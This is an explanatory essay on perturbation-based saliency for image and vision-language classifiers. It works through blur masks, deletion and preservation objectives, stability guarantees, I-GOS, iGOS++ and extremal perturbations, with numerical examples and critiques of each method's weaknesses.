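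The choice of test images can reverse a conclusion about a rule. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The rule "f outputs 'tumor' whenever a tumour is visible" could therefore do well on whole scans and badly on patched ones.

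Fong and Vedaldi accept that the loss depends on how the input is changed, and argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on the meaning of those changes. This is a fair reply if the tester reports the images, the regions and the replacement along with the loss. But it doesn't settle which changes to use, and two people who choose different ones can't compare their losses.

Another objection is that a rule can predict outputs without describing the mechanism that produces them. Fong and Vedaldi focus mainly on what a classifier has learned to do, rather than how it does it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes simplified models of a complex system from explanations as philosophers and sociologists understand them. Such models can teach trained professionals to predict the system's decisions and anticipate how it might break. The paper likens them to a do-it-yourself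 kit that lets practitioners answer "what if" questions themselves.

How much this matters depends partly on the inputs. The earlier classifier responds only to boats, which nearly always appear with water. On ordinary photographs, the rule "f outputs 'boat' whenever there is water" may therefore have both high accuracy and a high Turner score. The Turner score is proportional to the covariance between E and f, so it can't distinguish a feature the classifier uses from one that accompanies it. Removing the water and leaving the boat would show that the classifier doesn't rely on water, because its boat score would stay high. Rules about perturbations are therefore better evidence of what the output depends on than rules about ordinary images.

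These rules still don't show how the network computes its outputs. Two networks with different internal computations could respond identically to every perturbation, and no rule about their outputs would distinguish them. This limitation is minor for someone who wants to know whether the spoon or the jar drives the "chocolate sauce" score, but serious for an engineer who wants to know which part of the network to repair.

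The learned blur mask fits the account of explanations as predictive rules only loosely. The general search averages a rule's failures over many inputs, whereas the mask search lowers the score on one photograph and penalises the size of the blurred region. It never tests a prediction on fresh perturbations. The implied rule is that blurring this region makes the score collapse, and when the search ends, the only evidence for that rule is the image the search produced.

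Fong and Vedaldi partly address this problem. They argue that an explanation, like any predictor, should generalise, so they add small random shifts during the search to stop the mask from depending on exact pixel positions. They also tested simplified masks with other replacements on 5,000 images. A more direct remedy would be to fix the region after the search, draw new widths, offsets and replacements, and report how often the score collapses. LIME comes closer to the definition, because its weighted sum predicts a score for every combination of visible segments. Anyone can check those predictions against the classifier's scores on combinations left out of the fit.

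### Rules with a guaranteed reach

Some recent work states a rule's inputs and prediction in advance and bounds how often the prediction can fail. Under this rule, if the patches that an explanation marks as important are visible, uncovering more patches does not change the label.

This rule fails easily. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a picture that a vision transformer labels "goldfish". The label stays the same when only the top quarter of patches ranked by SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, is visible. Uncovering one more patch changes the label to "axolotl".

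Checking every possible addition is infeasible. If 16 of 64 patches are marked, there are 2^48, or about 280 trillion, ways to choose which of the others to uncover. Xue and colleagues therefore limit the rule to at most r additional patches, where r is the radius, and change the classifier so that they can prove the rule holds. Their smoothed classifier keeps each visible patch with probability λ, hides it otherwise, and averages the outputs over many such random masks.

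An added patch can affect the average only through the masks that keep it, which are a fraction λ of the total. It can therefore move the probability of any class by at most λ. In the worst case, the leading class loses λ and the runner-up gains λ, so each added patch closes the gap between them by at most 2λ. The label is safe up to a radius of

r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

where p_A and p_B are the two highest class probabilities with only the marked patches visible. If they are 0.7 and 0.2 and λ is 1/4, the radius is 1.

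The guarantee holds for every combination within the radius, but the radius is small. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the formula never certifies more than 2 of the 64 patches with λ = 1/4, or more than 4 with λ = 1/8. Lowering λ hides more of the image and makes the classifier less accurate, especially ResNet-50. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the label, it often stayed the same with additions of up to half the image, which suggests that the formula is very conservative. They also point out that an explanation that marks every patch is perfectly stable, but such an explanation is as uninformative as the rotation rule with an angle of zero.

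*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the rule holds instead of testing whether it always does. Its stability rate τ_r is the probability that the label stays the same when a random set of up to r extra patches is uncovered, with every such set equally likely. In the terms used above, the rule's loss is 1 − τ_r.

Estimating the rate requires only running the original classifier on N random sets and counting. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the estimate lies within ε of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

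N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Jin and colleagues set ε and δ to 0.1, which gives N = 150. If the label stays the same in 141 of 150 runs, the estimate is 0.94, and they can claim with 90% confidence that the true rate is at least 0.84. The number of runs doesn't depend on the classifier, the number of patches or the radius. Halving ε to 0.05 raises it to 600.

The same bound holds for any rule that the tester fixes before drawing independent samples. The blur rule was right on 92 of 100 copies and ε is about 0.12, so with 90% confidence its loss is at most about 0.20. The bound would not apply if the tester had picked the rule because it did well on those 100 copies. The term M in Turner's formula accounts for such a choice.

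Jin and colleagues tested image classifiers on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They divided each photograph into 196 patches, used the top 25% (49 patches) as the explanation, and replaced hidden patches with zeros. LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than marking patches at random. The differences between methods were less clear on a language model.

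An explanation can have a high stability rate even when revealing a few particular patches changes the label. In one photograph of a loggerhead turtle, uncovering three particular patches beyond those marked by LIME changed the label to "coral reef". Suppose that one of the 147 hidden patches always changes the label when it becomes visible. A random set of up to three patches includes it at most about 2% of the time, so the stability rate would still be about 0.98. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is statistical and may not be enough where someone could deliberately choose the worst patches. They also offer a stricter version, called hard stability, which requires the label to stay the same in every run. However, even after 150 successes in a row, the label could still change on up to about 1.5% of sets, at 90% confidence.

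The radius can also be much larger than the number of patches a random set uncovers. With 147 hidden patches, a random set at radius 100 typically uncovers only about 74, because every set within the radius is equally likely and far more sets contain about 74 patches than 100. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that uncovers exactly k patches, which would be easier to interpret.

Another weakness is that the rule compares the label after uncovering patches with the label for the marked patches alone, not with the label for the full image. If a classifier outputs "healthy" whenever much of a scan is black, a useless explanation could get a high stability rate. Xue and colleagues have a separate condition for this, called consistency, which requires the marked patches alone to produce the same label as the full image. Checking it takes one run of the classifier on each.

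## Finding the smallest blur that changes the prediction

Fong and Vedaldi's search finds the region to blur, whereas stability and consistency checks start from a region that another method has already marked. The search adjusts all of the mask's values together to minimise a combination of the amount of blur and the target score.

### Deletion and preservation

The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the target score collapse:

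minimise over m: λ·Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Here Φ(x₀; m) is the photograph x₀ blurred with the mask m, and f_c is the target score for class c, which is a probability in this method. Since m(u) is 1 where a pixel stays sharp, the first term adds up the blur, and λ sets its weight. Minimizing the second term alone could blur the whole picture, while minimizing the first alone would blur nothing.

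The preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is blurred:

minimise over m: λ·Σ_u m(u) − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The first term now charges for whatever stays sharp, and the minus sign rewards a high score.

Neither formula includes a threshold for how far a score must fall to count as a collapse. The search keeps blurring as long as the score drops by more than the blur penalty rises. Fong and Vedaldi set λ to 0.0001, so blurring all 784 cells of their mask adds a penalty of about 0.08, and blurring one more cell is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001.

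The preservation objective also rewards scores above the original one, so it favours blurring any region that lowers the class score. Blurring the pickup truck's bumper raised the "pickup" probability from 0.717 to 0.850. A preservation search would tend to blur the bumper, which both reduces the sharp area and raises the score. A deletion search would tend to leave it sharp.

Fong and Vedaldi compared deletion and preservation masks by eye and found that the deletion masks looked better. They explain that an image always contains some evidence to delete, but if the classifier already gives the target a low score, a preservation mask may need artifacts to raise that score. A few of their preservation searches were also numerically unstable.

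Preserving the prediction can still work as the main objective. *NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) runs two copies of a classifier, one on the intact image and one on the masked image, and adjusts the mask so that the second copy keeps the first copy's label. Penalties favour small, smooth masks. The masks marked car tyres and aeroplane wings, among other parts. But the only evaluation is visual inspection of examples, and the method fades pixels to black, which is more likely to create artifacts than blurring them.

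### When two places hold the evidence

The two objectives can give different answers for the same picture. In the earlier picture with two separate places, A and B, the classifier needs only one of them, so its score is the higher of the two places' scores, max(a, b). A second classifier needs both, so its score is the lower one, min(a, b). Suppose a and b are each 0.9 when the place is visible and 0 when it is blurred. The region is what a deletion mask blurs or a preservation mask keeps, and each place in it adds 0.1 to the size penalty. The table gives the total that each search minimises.

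| Region | Deletion, either suffices | Deletion, both needed | Preservation, either suffices | Preservation, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither place | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| One place | 1.0 | **0.1** | **−0.8** | 0.1 |
| Both places | **0.2** | 0.2 | −0.7 | **−0.7** |

If either place is enough for the prediction, covering one changes nothing, so the deletion region is both places and the preservation region is just one. If both are necessary, covering either one sharply lowers the score, so the deletion region is one place and the preservation region is both.

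A deletion mask that marks only A therefore doesn't show that B is irrelevant. B may be just as necessary, but the search can leave it sharp because blurring A is enough to change the prediction. Which of the two it marks depends on where it starts. A preservation search would reveal B in this case, because it keeps both places sharp when the classifier needs both.

The result also depends on the penalty for blurring. If the penalty were 0.5 per place instead of 0.1, blurring both places would incur a penalty of 1.0 to remove a score of only 0.9. The deletion search on the first classifier would then leave the picture unblurred, even though the evidence is visible.

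### The 2017 search step by step

Fong and Vedaldi add a smoothness penalty and random shifts to the deletion objective:

minimise over m: λ₁·Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂·Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); M))]

M is the enlarged mask, and E_τ is an average over small random shifts τ of the photograph. The middle term is the total-variation penalty, which raises the difference between each mask cell and its neighbours to the power β and adds up the results. The standard settings for GoogLeNet are λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. The search runs as follows.

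1. Blur a disc at the centre of the picture, trying radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5. Choose the smallest disc that achieves at least 99% of the drop that blurring the whole picture would cause. If the intact score is 0.90 and the fully blurred score is 0.10, the disc must bring the score down to 0.108. If no disc does, start with everything blurred.
2. Soften the edge of the disc with a Gaussian of σ = 10 and shrink the result to a grid of 28 by 28 cells. This is the starting mask.
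3. Enlarge the mask by a factor of 8, to 224 by 224 pixels, and smooth it with a Gaussian of σ = 5.
4. Shift the photograph relative to the mask by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3. (The supplement describes a range centred on zero instead.)
5. Blur each pixel with a width of 10·(1 − m(u)), using the enlarged mask, and run the classifier.
6. Work out how the total would change with each of the 784 cells, and move the cells a small step downhill with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.1. Keep all values between 0 and 1.
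7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the search has taken 300 steps.

The starting disc is useful because a gradient only shows the effect of changing one cell at a time. If either A or B is enough for the prediction, slightly fading one has no effect while the other is visible. A search that starts from the intact picture therefore gets no signal, even though blurring both would sharply lower the score. Starting with a disc that covers both avoids this problem. The score is then close to its minimum and nearly flat, so at first the penalties mostly drive the search, shrinking the blurred area until the probability starts to rise.

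Fong and Vedaldi also tried starting with random values and with all cells at 0, 0.5 or 1. They found that a disc roughly covering the object worked best.

Setting β = 3 steers the search towards regions with soft edges, because it penalizes abrupt changes more than gradual ones. A jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cells adds a penalty of 0.01 × 1³ = 0.01. Spreading the same change over four steps of 0.25 adds 0.01 × 4 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.0006, or one sixteenth as much. With β = 1, the two penalties would be equal.

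### Artifact masks

A search that allows any mask may find one that lowers the score by adding a pattern to the image instead of hiding the evidence. Fong and Vedaldi show two of these artifact masks. The mask for a photograph of a cup had swirls along the rim, and it reduced the "espresso" probability from 0.9964 to 0.0000. The mask for a photograph of a maypole added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole unchanged, and it reduced the "maypole" probability from 0.9568 to 0.0000.

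These masks resemble adversarial examples, which are images with a faint added pattern that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Both come from using gradients to search for a change that lowers a score, and nothing in the search favors changes that occur in real photographs. Fong and Vedaldi note that the artifacts reveal something about the network, but not how it behaves on ordinary pictures.

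Replacing part of an image with a constant colour can create artifacts more easily than blurring it. If an even sky has a brightness of 0.9 and the replacement is a grey of 0.5, the mask can produce any shape there with a contrast of 0.4. Blurring this sky leaves it unchanged, so the mask can't create a shape. Noise can add grain anywhere in the picture. Blur can still create patterns in areas with a lot of detail, but they are smoother and usually fainter.

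The maypole search used the standard penalty weights, 0.0001 for size and 0.01 for total variation. Unlike the standard search, it used a constant colour and lowered the scores of the five most likely classes instead of one. The penalties alone were therefore not enough to prevent an artifact. The espresso search combined all three replacements and used penalties ten times weaker.

Each of the other safeguards restricts the patterns the mask can form. The coarse grid leaves 784 adjustable values instead of 50,176, so the mask can't contain fine lines. The random shifts penalise patterns that work only in an exact position, but they hardly affect a broad region, because a shift of 3 pixels is less than half a cell.

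In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), Qi, Khorram and Li measured what happens without some of these safeguards. Their method, I-GOS, is a later version of the same search that also adds random noise to the image while computing gradients. Their deletion score is the area under the falling probability curve, as in the RISE comparison, so lower is better. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred picture and restore the most important pixels first, so higher is better. An artifact mask should do well on deletion but badly on insertion, because sharpening only a patch of sky doesn't show the network a maypole. These are the results for the VGG19 network, with masks of two sizes.

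| Version of I-GOS | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No total-variation penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

Without the total-variation penalty, the deletion score improves slightly and the insertion score gets much worse, as we would expect from artifact masks. The insertion score worsens much less on the 28 by 28 grid, so the coarse grid alone seems to prevent many of the artifacts.

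Fong and Vedaldi also checked their masks by smoothing each finished mask, thresholding it to get a region with hard edges, and replacing that region with blur, a constant colour or noise. Across 5,000 images, the score fell quickly with all three replacements as they raised the threshold. This is fairly good evidence against artifacts, since the simplified region no longer contains the details of the learned pattern. It is weaker evidence that the region matters more than others of the same size, because a higher threshold also removes more of the picture, and the test didn't compare the region with random ones of equal size.

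### What the safeguards cost

The search's most visible weakness is that it misses small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attributed to the penalties on size and total variation. This can happen because, under their settings, one fully blurred cell surrounded by sharp cells has a total-variation penalty of 0.04 from its four abrupt edges, 400 times its size penalty. If the target probability is only 0.03 to begin with, blurring the cell can't lower it enough to offset that penalty. Smoothing the enlarged mask also weakens an isolated cell to about a third of full strength, so the blur width there reaches only about 3 pixels instead of 10. On COCO photographs of everyday scenes, the masks were worse for small or partly hidden objects but did surprisingly well on some very small traffic lights.

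The same penalties produce rounded blobs. A blob is easy to read, but its outline is a poor guide to the outline of the evidence, especially for thin structures. Qi and colleagues give the example of a daddy longlegs, which has very thin legs. At full resolution, I-GOS with added noise marked the whole legs. Without noise, it got a low score from a sparser mask, and they suggest that breaking each leg may have been enough. If a leg counts only when it is unbroken, the smallest deletion is a short gap, which resembles the case of the classifier that needs both A and B.

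The penalty weights have to be set for each use. In the object localization test, Fong and Vedaldi made the size penalty ten times larger, lowered β to 2 and suppressed the top five classes instead of one to get sharper masks that covered more of the object. When they masked the network's internal layers instead of the image, smaller grids needed a stronger size penalty and a weaker total-variation penalty. In VGG-16, for example, the size penalty ranged from 0.00005 on a 112 by 112 grid to 0.01 on a 7 by 7 grid.

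It is less clear how much the weights matter in practice. Qi and colleagues ran the 2017 search on 28 by 28 masks with both weights multiplied by 1, 10 and 100. The deletion score rose from 0.106 to 0.118 and 0.134, while the insertion score fell only from 0.534 to 0.531 and 0.521. Averages over many images can hide large changes in single masks, but these give no sign that the method fails when the weights are somewhat wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points to a more thorough remedy, which is to fix the area of the mask in advance so that no size penalty is needed.

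The centred start may also bias the masks towards the middle of the picture. Suppose the classifier needs two features, A at the centre and B near a corner. The smallest effective disc then covers only A, and a local search starting there is unlikely to move to B. If either feature is enough for the prediction, the disc has to grow until it reaches B as well, so the bias should be weaker. Objects in photographs are often near the centre, so the start is a sensible guess, but this also makes any bias hard to notice. A direct test would start the search from discs in several places and compare the masks.

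The search sometimes fails. The masks for one "vestment" and one "passenger car" covered only a small part of the object, and a mask for "picket fence" marked grass. The search was unstable on several networks for one photograph of a holster that even people find hard to make out. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such a failure may be informative about the quality of the image.

### What the masks revealed

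The search is most useful in cases like the "chocolate sauce" picture, where a person would probably have tested the jar before the spoon. The earlier test with plain boxes showed that blurring the spoon weakened the prediction far more than blurring the jar.

This classifier falls between the extremes of the two-place example. The two objects can't each be enough alone, because the score fell when the spoon was blurred and the jar was still clear. But the classifier doesn't strictly need both, because more than half of the score remained when the jar was blurred. Fong and Vedaldi describe the spoon, a Pekinese dog's face and the upper half of the truck as "minimally sufficient parts", but deletion shows only that the score depends on these parts while the rest of the picture is visible. Showing that the spoon, for example, is sufficient would require a preservation test, with everything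 except the spoon blurred.

Such tests can also help choose between conflicting heatmaps. Two heatmaps marked different parts of the pickup truck as important, and blurring a box over each part could show which one the score depended on.

Fong and Vedaldi looked through the masks for different animals and noticed that faces seemed to matter more than feet. They then took 3,558 images, from 76 classes of vertebrates, in which annotators had marked the visible eyes and feet. They averaged the mask over a 5 by 5 window around each marked point. A low value means strong blur and therefore an important region. In all 76 classes, the average was lower at the eyes than at the feet.

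The difference varied a lot between groups of animals, as figures in Fong and Vedaldi's supplement show. A ratio of 1 would mean that eyes and feet matter equally.

| Group | Classes | Mask value at feet divided by value at eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 |
| Medium mammals | 14 | 3.49 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 |
| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 |

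Among single classes, tigers had a ratio of 3.82 and bison only 1.07.

The result holds in all 76 classes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is better evidence about heads than about eyes, because the cells are 8 pixels wide and the smoothing spreads them further. Feet also tend to be near the bottom of a photograph, so a bias towards the centre would produce a difference in the same direction. Blurring discs of equal size over the eyes and the feet, then comparing the drops in score, would avoid both the penalties and the centred start.

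The method was also applied to adversarial examples. Masks for these images looked abnormal, and a second network trained to tell them from masks for clean images was right 93.6% of the time. Applying the mask to the adversarial image also restored the classifier's label for the clean image in 40.64% of 5,000 cases. Blur averages away fine noise wherever it is, so showing that the mask had found the false evidence would require a comparison with equally strong blur in other places.

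For the class "sunglasses", GoogLeNet labelled only 4 of 50 test images correctly, yet most of the masks marked the glasses. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the network had learned reasonably well what sunglasses look like. The masks partly support this, but a deletion mask locates the evidence for a class without showing whether it is enough to outscore the other classes. When Fong and Vedaldi suppressed the top five predicted classes instead, the masks marked what had led the network to the wrong labels.

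### Following the average slope

The 2017 search is slow and can get stuck before it finds the best mask. On the same objective, where lower is better, I-GOS reached a lower total than the 2017 search at all three settings of the penalty weights, for example 0.224 against 0.335 at the lowest weights. Qi and colleagues also show masks from the 2017 search that highlight a person for "yawl", a type of sailing boat, and grass for "impala". These masks alone don't prove an error, because the classifier might be using the person or the grass.

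I-GOS replaces the slope at the current mask with an average of slopes on the way to a fully blurred picture:

(1/S) · Σ_s ∂f_c(Φ(x₀; (s/S)·m)) / ∂m

The sum runs from s = 1 to S, where S is usually 20. At s = S, the current mask is applied to the picture, and at s = 1 the picture is almost completely blurred. This average is a form of integrated gradients, an earlier technique for making heatmaps in a single pass. It is useful here because the blurred end of the path is already known to have a low score.

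The flute picture shows how blurring can give the search a clear signal even where the probability curve is flat. At a probability of 0.9973, the slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is only about 0.0027. Blurring the flute lowers the log-odds by about 13.2 and the probability by 0.9966, so the average slope over that drop is 0.9966/13.2 ≈ 0.076, about 28 times as steep.

Each averaged slope requires many runs of the network, so I-GOS tries several step lengths and takes the longest one that lowers the total enough. It needed 13 steps on average. On ResNet-50 with a 28 by 28 mask, one image took 5.7 seconds, compared with 14.7 seconds for the 2017 search, which took up to 500 steps. The deletion score improved from 0.115 to 0.106 and the insertion score from 0.556 to 0.599.

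I-GOS still sometimes produces artifact masks. Qi and colleagues found that such searches usually work badly if the classifier's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a page from a toolkit for explaining AI models, gives the same warning. Poor results on wrong predictions matter because these are often the ones people most want explained.

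### Deleting and preserving with one mask

*iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2020), the next method from the same group, uses the insertion test during the search as well as afterwards. It learns one mask for deletion and one for insertion, then multiplies them to get the final mask. Blurring the final region must lower the score, and leaving only that region sharp must keep it high. The marks in the maypole's sky would meet the first condition but not the second.

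They also changed the smoothness penalty so that it mainly discourages changes in the mask where the picture itself doesn't change. The penalty for an edge in the mask is then small along the outline of an object but large in the middle of an empty sky.

Requiring both conditions makes the search less likely to leave evidence out, but the final mask no longer shows whether either place suffices or the classifier needs both. In the two-place example, the total is the score after deletion, minus the score after preservation, plus 0.1 for each place in the region. If either place suffices, marking one gives 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.1 and marking both gives 0 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7. If the classifier needs both, marking one gives 0 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 and marking both again gives −0.7. The combined search marks A and B in each case because that gives the lower total.

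*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review by the same group, reports that iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% on 28 by 28 masks. Some improvement was expected because the search now optimises something close to that score. The review's medical example is more persuasive. For a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, the masks sometimes marked characters printed on the image, while Grad-CAM's coarse maps had pointed only to the general area of the chest. This happened even though the network had trained on more than 10,000 images.

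Newer methods change the shape of the mask or go back to a single objective. *Extremal Contours* (2025) replaces the grid with a closed outline whose radius varies smoothly with direction, and optimises the kept and deleted images together. This prevents the mask from drawing swirls on a cup, but a single outline can't cover two separate places without including some of the area between them. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses a preservation mask and reports an insertion score 8.07 points higher than that of iGOS++ (95% confidence interval 6.53 to 9.56), though insertion is the test that most resembles a preservation objective.

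### Masks for models that answer in words

A vision-language model produces its answer in pieces called tokens, each with its own probability, so it doesn't give a single score for the whole answer. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) therefore had to build a target score before they could use iGOS++.

The method compares each token's probability when the model sees the real picture with its probability when the picture is completely blurred, keeping the question and answer fixed. If the answer names the painter Leonardo da Vinci, the later tokens of the name hardly depend on the picture, because the first token already makes them predictable. The method therefore keeps only tokens whose log-probability falls by more than a threshold when the picture is blurred, and adds up their log-probabilities to get the target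 score.

This first step is a removal test on the whole image, and it showed that some answers barely depend on the picture. For the model LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images, blurring the whole image lowered the answer's probability by less than 30% in 25.3% of cases. Xing and colleagues excluded every question on which at least one model showed no clear drop. This left 35% of MMVP, so their findings about which parts of an image models rely on apply to a selected minority of its questions.

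They also simplified the search to a single mask that has to satisfy both conditions. Separate masks gave slightly better scores in most comparisons but took 19.1 seconds per example instead of 7.4. On MMVP, blur gave an insertion score of 0.811, compared with 0.696 for noise and 0.644 for a blank image. On another benchmark, noise had a slightly better deletion score than blur. The insertion test itself starts from a replacement image, so some of these differences may come from the scoring rather than the masks.

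The masks helped to explain some mistakes. When LLaVA-OneVision was asked about the colour of a flower's petals, it answered "yellow", and the mask marked the pistil at the centre instead of the petals. Xing and colleagues also describe this model as "disjunctive", because it focuses on specific regions, and another, Cambrian, as "compositional", because it uses the whole picture. The masks show how widely the evidence is spread, but a single mask that meets both conditions can't show that a model treats regions as alternatives, because it marks regions A and B whether the model needs only one of them or both.

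*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), a competing paper, claims that iGOS++ marks irrelevant background when applied to LLaVA-1.5. Its evidence is a set of example pictures, but background that looks irrelevant to a person may still affect the model's answer. Blurring the marked background in those pictures would show whether it does.

A more basic obstacle is access to gradients, which all these searches need. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that many of the best-performing multimodal models only let outsiders submit inputs and read outputs. Testers of those models have to go back to methods that only run the model, such as sliding patches and random masks, and each run takes far more compute than it did for GoogLeNet.

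## Fixing how much of the image may stay sharp

The 2017 search adds up a target score, an amount of blur and a measure of roughness. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi object in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that these quantities have no common unit. Changing their weights changes the mask, and there is no clear way to compare the results. One setting might keep 10% of a picture sharp and preserve a probability of 0.7, while another keeps 20% and preserves 0.9. To choose between the two masks, someone has to decide how much added probability justifies keeping another 10% of the picture sharp.

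A size penalty can also make some sizes unreachable. Suppose the best mask preserves a probability of 0 with nothing sharp, 0.2 with 10% sharp and 0.9 with 20% sharp. With a penalty of λ per percentage point of sharp area, the totals to maximise are 0, 0.2 − 10λ and 0.9 − 20λ. The 10% mask beats the empty one only if λ is below 0.02, and it beats the 20% mask only if λ is above 0.07. No λ meets both conditions, so adjusting the penalty cannot find the best 10% mask for this image.

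### The best mask of a given area

The 2019 method fixes the area first and then searches for the mask with the highest score:

m_a = argmax over m in M of f_c(Φ(x₀; m)), subject to Σ_u m(u) = a·n

Here n is the number of pixels, a is the fraction of the picture that may stay sharp, and M is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. For a 224 × 224 picture and a = 0.1, the mask keeps about 5,018 pixels. Size and smoothness are now constraints on every candidate mask, so the search only has to improve the score.

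Repeating the search for different areas gives the smallest sufficient area:

a* = min { a : f_c(Φ(x₀; m_a)) ≥ f₀ }

The threshold f₀ is the score that the sharp region has to reach. In most of the experiments, the score is VGG16's logit for the correct class, f₀ is that logit on the intact picture, and the sharp areas are 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi call the resulting masks extremal perturbations.

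They also allow f₀ to be a fraction of the original score, which makes less sense for logits than for probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if this raises the target logit from 20 to 30, a 90% threshold permits a drop of 3 instead of 2. Even with the full logit as the threshold, the label can change if another class's logit rises. The published implementation, Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, can address this by maximising the gap between the target logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

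*Extremal Contours* returns to a weighted area term, arguing that the weight expresses a preference the user can choose, because at the best mask it equals the improvement in the rest of the objective per unit of extra area. This addresses the complaint that the weight has no meaning, but not the problem of unreachable sizes. The paper also sets a target area to compare different sizes.

### Holding the area fixed

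A gradient search needs a smooth measure of how far a mask is from the required area. The 2019 method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a reference list r_a, which contains (1 − a)·n zeros followed by a·n ones:

R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

Take a picture of ten pixels with a = 0.3.

| Position after sorting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
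| Mask value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lists differ by 0.2 in two places, so the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The search reduces the loss by moving the 0.2 towards 0 and the 0.8 towards 1. Sorting records which pixel each value came from, so each correction goes to the right pixel.

A penalty on the total alone would be zero here, because the values already add up to 3. It would also be zero for a mask with 0.3 everywhere, which blurs the whole picture a little less than fully. The sorted loss of that mask is 7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7² = 2.1, so the search moves away from it towards masks in which each pixel is either sharp or fully blurred.

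The search maximises f_c(Φ(x₀; m)) − λ·R_a(m), so it again uses a weight, λ. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi argue that this doesn't bring back the trade-off, because they make λ as large as the numerics allow. They start it at 300 and double it twice. In the published code, λ grows by 0.35% at each of 800 steps, from 300 to about 4,900, and the loss is an average over pixels. Keeping an extra 1% of the pixels sharp therefore lowers the objective by 3 logits at the start and about 49 at the end. The paper's plot for a porcupine photograph spans only 35 logits, so the limit on area is effectively hard.

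λ may still influence the shape of the mask. In their *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* (2019), Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi explain that a smooth mask never matches the reference exactly, because its edges contain intermediate values. They welcome this, since it favours short outlines and compact regions. But λ multiplies the remaining loss too, and two equal discs have about 1.4 times the outline of one disc with the same total area. A large λ could therefore favour one region over two. Rerunning the search with different final weights would show how much this matters.

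The sharp regions may also be larger than their nominal areas. The published code measures area as a share of a padded mask, which under the default settings is 260 pixels wide for a 224-pixel picture. A 10% target therefore gives 6,760 sharp pixels, which cover 13.5% of the picture if they all lie inside it. If the published experiments measured area in the same way, many of their regions were about a third larger than stated.

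### Smooth masks that reach full strength

The set M excludes masks with fine detail because that detail could create artifacts. The method builds each smooth mask m from a coarse grid of adjustable values, m̄. Ordinary smoothing, as in the 2017 search, averages each value with its neighbours, so a small region can never become fully sharp.

Max-convolution takes the largest weighted neighbour instead of the average:

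m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m̄(v)

The kernel k equals 1 at distance 0 and falls with distance. Each grid value produces a soft-edged disc, and the highest value applies where discs overlap. For example, k could be 1 at the centre, 0.5 one pixel away and 0 further out.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid values m̄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
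| Max-convolution | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The supplement proves that m(u) is never below m̄(u) and that the mask never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does. In practice, the method uses a softened maximum, because a strict one would send each pixel's correction to only one grid value.

The paper prints the kernel's profile as k(z) = exp(max{0, z − 1}²/4), but the exponent is missing a minus sign. As printed, k equals 1 up to z = 1 and then grows, to 2.7 at z = 3 and 55 at z = 5. With the minus sign, k falls to 0.37 and 0.02 at those points, which fits the paper's description of discs that are flat in the middle and then decay. The proof also requires k to stay between 0 and 1.

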